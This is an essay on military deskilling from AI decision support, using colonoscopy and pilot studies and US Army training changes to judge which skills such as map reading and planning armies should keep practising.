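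Navigation is the clearest case for keeping an old skill. Peña (2026), a colonel in the Mexican Army, describes officers who use GPS to find drug plantations in rugged country and may struggle to get back to base if the battery dies. Those officers at least know that they need a map. If an enemy feeds the receiver false signals, it shows a wrong position that looks normal, and only someone who can match the hills and streams to the map is likely to notice.

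In target identification, soldiers must still be able to recognise vehicles themselves. Scouts have to do it without a label on the screen, and analysts have to do it to correct wrong labels. But a headquarters that loses its detector will have to search less ground, however much its analysts have practised.

Planning is the hardest task to divide between soldiers and machines, because officers learn to judge plans partly by writing them. A captain who has seen several of their own plans fail for lack of fuel is more likely to notice when a machine's plan ignores limits on resources, as Donovan's did at the Army War College. That captain doesn't need to produce every chart in the seven-step planning process by hand, but if the computers fail at night, the brigade still needs a plan that its battalions can carry out by morning.

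### Do people lose skills when they work with AI?

The best-known evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and then used it or not depending on the date of the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the software was introduced.

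Before the introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 unaided examinations. Afterwards they did so in 22.4 per cent of 648. The difference was 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

A before-and-after comparison cannot show that the AI caused the fall. In January 2022 Poland suspended its screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. If the extra work hurried the doctors, that alone might explain the fall, but the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than before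 it was introduced, though that difference could be due to chance. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex did not remove the fall in unaided detection.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less focused and less motivated when they worked alone. If so, the doctors still had their ability, and their attention might return once they knew no help was coming.

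A later trial fits that explanation. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
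| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. The Polish doctors worked unaided on some days but still used AI on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline in Poland may have been a temporary effect that disappears some time after doctors stop using AI.

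The Norwegian trial's results are also uncertain. Its estimate for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall to about 23 per cent or a rise to about 31. The inexperienced doctors' last phase came on average 17 months after their first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the October 2026 review that described the mammogram experiment, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

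Maven's analysts do similar work to these doctors, since they also look for uncommon objects in images on which software has drawn boxes. A headquarters that uses Maven every day and loses it for one night would be in the position of the Polish doctors, whose detection rate fell by about a fifth. After a similar fall, analysts who used to find 80 of every 100 vehicles by eye would find about 63. A headquarters that loses Maven for months would be more like the Norwegians. But a laboratory can examine the growths that doctors remove, while analysts may never learn what they missed. Colonoscopies are also a poor guide to planning, which involves far more than spotting things.

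*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. According to Werfelman's *Use It or Lose It* (2015), the pilots could still scan instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they seldom practised. But thinking skills, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, had weakened. Inside Science quotes the team's suggestion that pilots may keep these thinking skills better if they actively supervise the automation.

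If soldiers are like pilots, they will still be able to aim a rifle after a year with few chances to shoot, but they may have trouble reading a map or making a plan. This is a concern because decision support systems mostly take over thinking tasks. However, the study of pilots was small and had no earlier scores for them, so it could not measure how much skill each pilot had lost.

There is much less evidence about soldiers. In Army Times' *Back to basics army dials up traditional soldiering once again* (2016), Dan Dailey, the Army's most senior enlisted soldier, was asked whether technology had degraded soldiers' skills and answered, "of course we have". That is an experienced opinion, not a measurement. *Is GPS reliance making troops less observant?* (Seck, 2026) describes a yearlong, $200,000 study with Pentagon funding that will use virtual reality to compare what people notice and remember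 with and without navigation aids. The study had not begun when the article was written in June. No published study appears to have measured whether soldiers lose skills by working with AI.

### Practical wisdom comes from deciding

Some writers expect moral judgement to fade in the same way. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls this "moral deskilling", in which people who leave hard moral choices to machines gradually lose the ability to make them. A human "on the loop", who supervises a system and can step in, gets less practice than one who makes the decisions, and *The Future of Military Virtue* (Vallor, 2013) argues that the risk remains significant under this arrangement.

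The argument goes back to Aristotle, who distinguished technical skill, which follows fixed rules, from *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. Practical wisdom is the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and choose well. No manual can list in advance everything that might matter, so people have to develop it through experience.

Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who both teach at the Army's Command and General Staff School, apply this to decision support systems in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*. They argue that repeated actions form a person's character, whether or not the person thinks about them. An officer who keeps accepting recommendations without reflection is therefore forming a habit of accepting them, so a tool can weaken an officer's judgement even if every recommendation is right. Ringquist and Thompson don't want officers to avoid AI, and say that someone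 who routinely ignores useful tools may lack prudence.

Güneysu (2026) makes a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*. Soldiers learn military virtues by repeated practice on the job, so Güneysu expects those virtues to wither if the weapons do the job instead.

Suppose a tool is better than a captain at telling which houses contain families. Letting the captain decide without it would be valuable practice, but more families would die. Few people would accept that, so the practice has to come from exercises, where mistakes kill nobody but less is at stake.

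Soldiers can also learn bad habits from practice. If +972's sources are right, Israeli officers repeatedly approved strikes they expected to kill many civilians. Making such decisions every day might weaken an officer's judgement as much as leaving them to a machine would. Officers need someone to question their choices afterwards.

Nobody appears to have measured moral deskilling in soldiers. Dobos and colleagues describe the worry, but in their experiment the machine's labels had no detectable effect on the trainee gunners, who were still making their own decisions, often bad ones. Rebera and Wood (2025) argue that the conduct of drone pilots in Ukraine shows that martial virtues still guide ethical decisions in a war full of new technology. But a pilot who watches a target and decides whether to attack is still practising that decision, unlike an officer who approves names from a list.

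### Officers who never learn the skill

Relying on AI could erode a colonel's ability to plan by hand, and a lieutenant who starts with AI may never acquire that ability. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that AI removes the conditions in which commanders develop *coup d'œil*, the ability to grasp a battlefield situation at a glance. An army might not notice the problem for years, because today's senior officers would still have the skill.

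Their case rests partly on research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even when the recommendations were demonstrably wrong. The West Point cadets followed only about 8 per cent of wrong recommendations, so the rate must depend heavily on the task and the people. Neither figure measures how officers change over a career.

However, in the nearest evidence, again from medicine, doctors who had learned with AI did better in later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained conventionally (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*). The study covered only six doctors. The box that the AI draws around a growth also teaches a beginner what to look for, and a laboratory can confirm whether the box was right. A lieutenant who reads a machine's plan may learn only what plans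 look like, and gets no such confirmation that the plan was right.

### Which skills can an army give up?

Every new tool makes some skills obsolete. A reader of Peña's article asked whether an army with early guns should have kept training archers for wet weather, when guns often failed, or put the effort into better guns. Another reader replied that modern soldiers don't carry longbows as a spare weapon but can easily carry a map. Someone who can read a map also understands GPS coordinates and does not have to follow the on-screen arrow blindly.

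The exchange suggests that a skill is worth keeping if soldiers could use it when the tool fails, or if they need it to notice the tool's mistakes. Map reading meets both conditions and archery meets neither. Typing out an order in the correct format also meets neither, because a short spoken order will do in an emergency.

Better equipment can reduce the need for a fallback. McCarty (2024), in *2nd Cavalry Regiment builds expertise ahead of new nav tech roll out*, describes soldiers in Germany learning to use a vehicle navigation system that resists jamming and false signals. But if the system rarely fails, soldiers will have less experience of coping when it does.

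AI may also help people learn. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, Vallor (2014) accepts that technology could improve moral skills but doubts that markets and culture are pushing it that way. In planning, the most promising use of AI is as an opponent in war games. A captain who needs a colleague to play the enemy might manage four games a year. Against a program, the same captain could play two a week, or about 100 a year, and see after each one where the plan failed.

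The captain might learn only how to beat the program. An instructor could guard against this by changing the program's tactics without warning and sometimes replacing it with a person. A fair test would compare officers who had practised against software with officers who had not, and make both groups plan without software. No published trial appears to have done this.

### What armies have changed, and what it costs

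The US Army has returned to basic navigation skills several times, either because soldiers keep losing them or because each new generation of leaders believes they have. In 2016 Dailey recommended relying on tools that an enemy could not interfere with, and said it was "pretty tough to mess with a map". In October 2022 his successor, Michael Grinston, announced plans to return land navigation to the Basic Leader Course, which prepares soldiers to become sergeants. The Army Reserve described six soldiers from an ordnance company who went out that month with a compass, a protractor and a map. In December 2026 the Army was again putting more emphasis on maps and compasses, according to *US Army must hone basics of maps, compasses amid tech frenzy* (Sampson, 2026).

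The list of basics is growing. *US soldiers must train on ‘new basics’ of unmanned systems, officials say* (Stassis, 2026) reported in October that soldiers would also have to learn about drones and other uncrewed equipment. Headquarters have started to practise with less technology. *Army Leaders Say AI Empowers Commanders* (MilitarySpot, 2026) describes an I Corps exercise in which soldiers carried out coordinated attacks while limiting their digital presence.

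Most of these changes concern navigation and communications, not machine advice. Hay, the Army psychologist who wrote for the Modern War Institute, wants units to practise with AI that is unavailable, manipulated or wrong, just as they practise with a compass when GPS fails. A staff learns to work without the tool when it is switched off and to check it when it is left on with planted errors, so a unit that has done only one of these exercises may be unprepared for the other problem. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want military academies to make students explain their command decisions in writing, challenge one another's reasoning and keep a way of working without computers. Neither article reports results from a unit or academy that has tried these proposals.

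Practising manual methods mainly takes time. Peña writes that commanders often cannot fit them into their training plans. The second reader answered that practising map reading requires only time, and that armies waste most of their training time anyway.

The staff college comparison gives a rough idea of how much time it would take to practise planning by hand. At the students' pace, a staff of 14 that analysed a mission by hand once a quarter would spend 280 person-hours a year, or 20 hours (two and a half working days) per officer. Two officers using AI agents would spend 16 person-hours in total. An army could find the time to practise one skill by hand, but the same training days must also cover the rest of the planning process, navigation, vehicle recognition and drones.

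Some practice can be part of ordinary work. A headquarters could have analysts search a small random share of images by eye before the software shows its boxes. The comparison would reveal targets the software had missed, and each analyst would build a record of unaided scores. If those scores fell by a fifth in three months, as the Polish doctors' detection rate did, the commander would know before the network failed.
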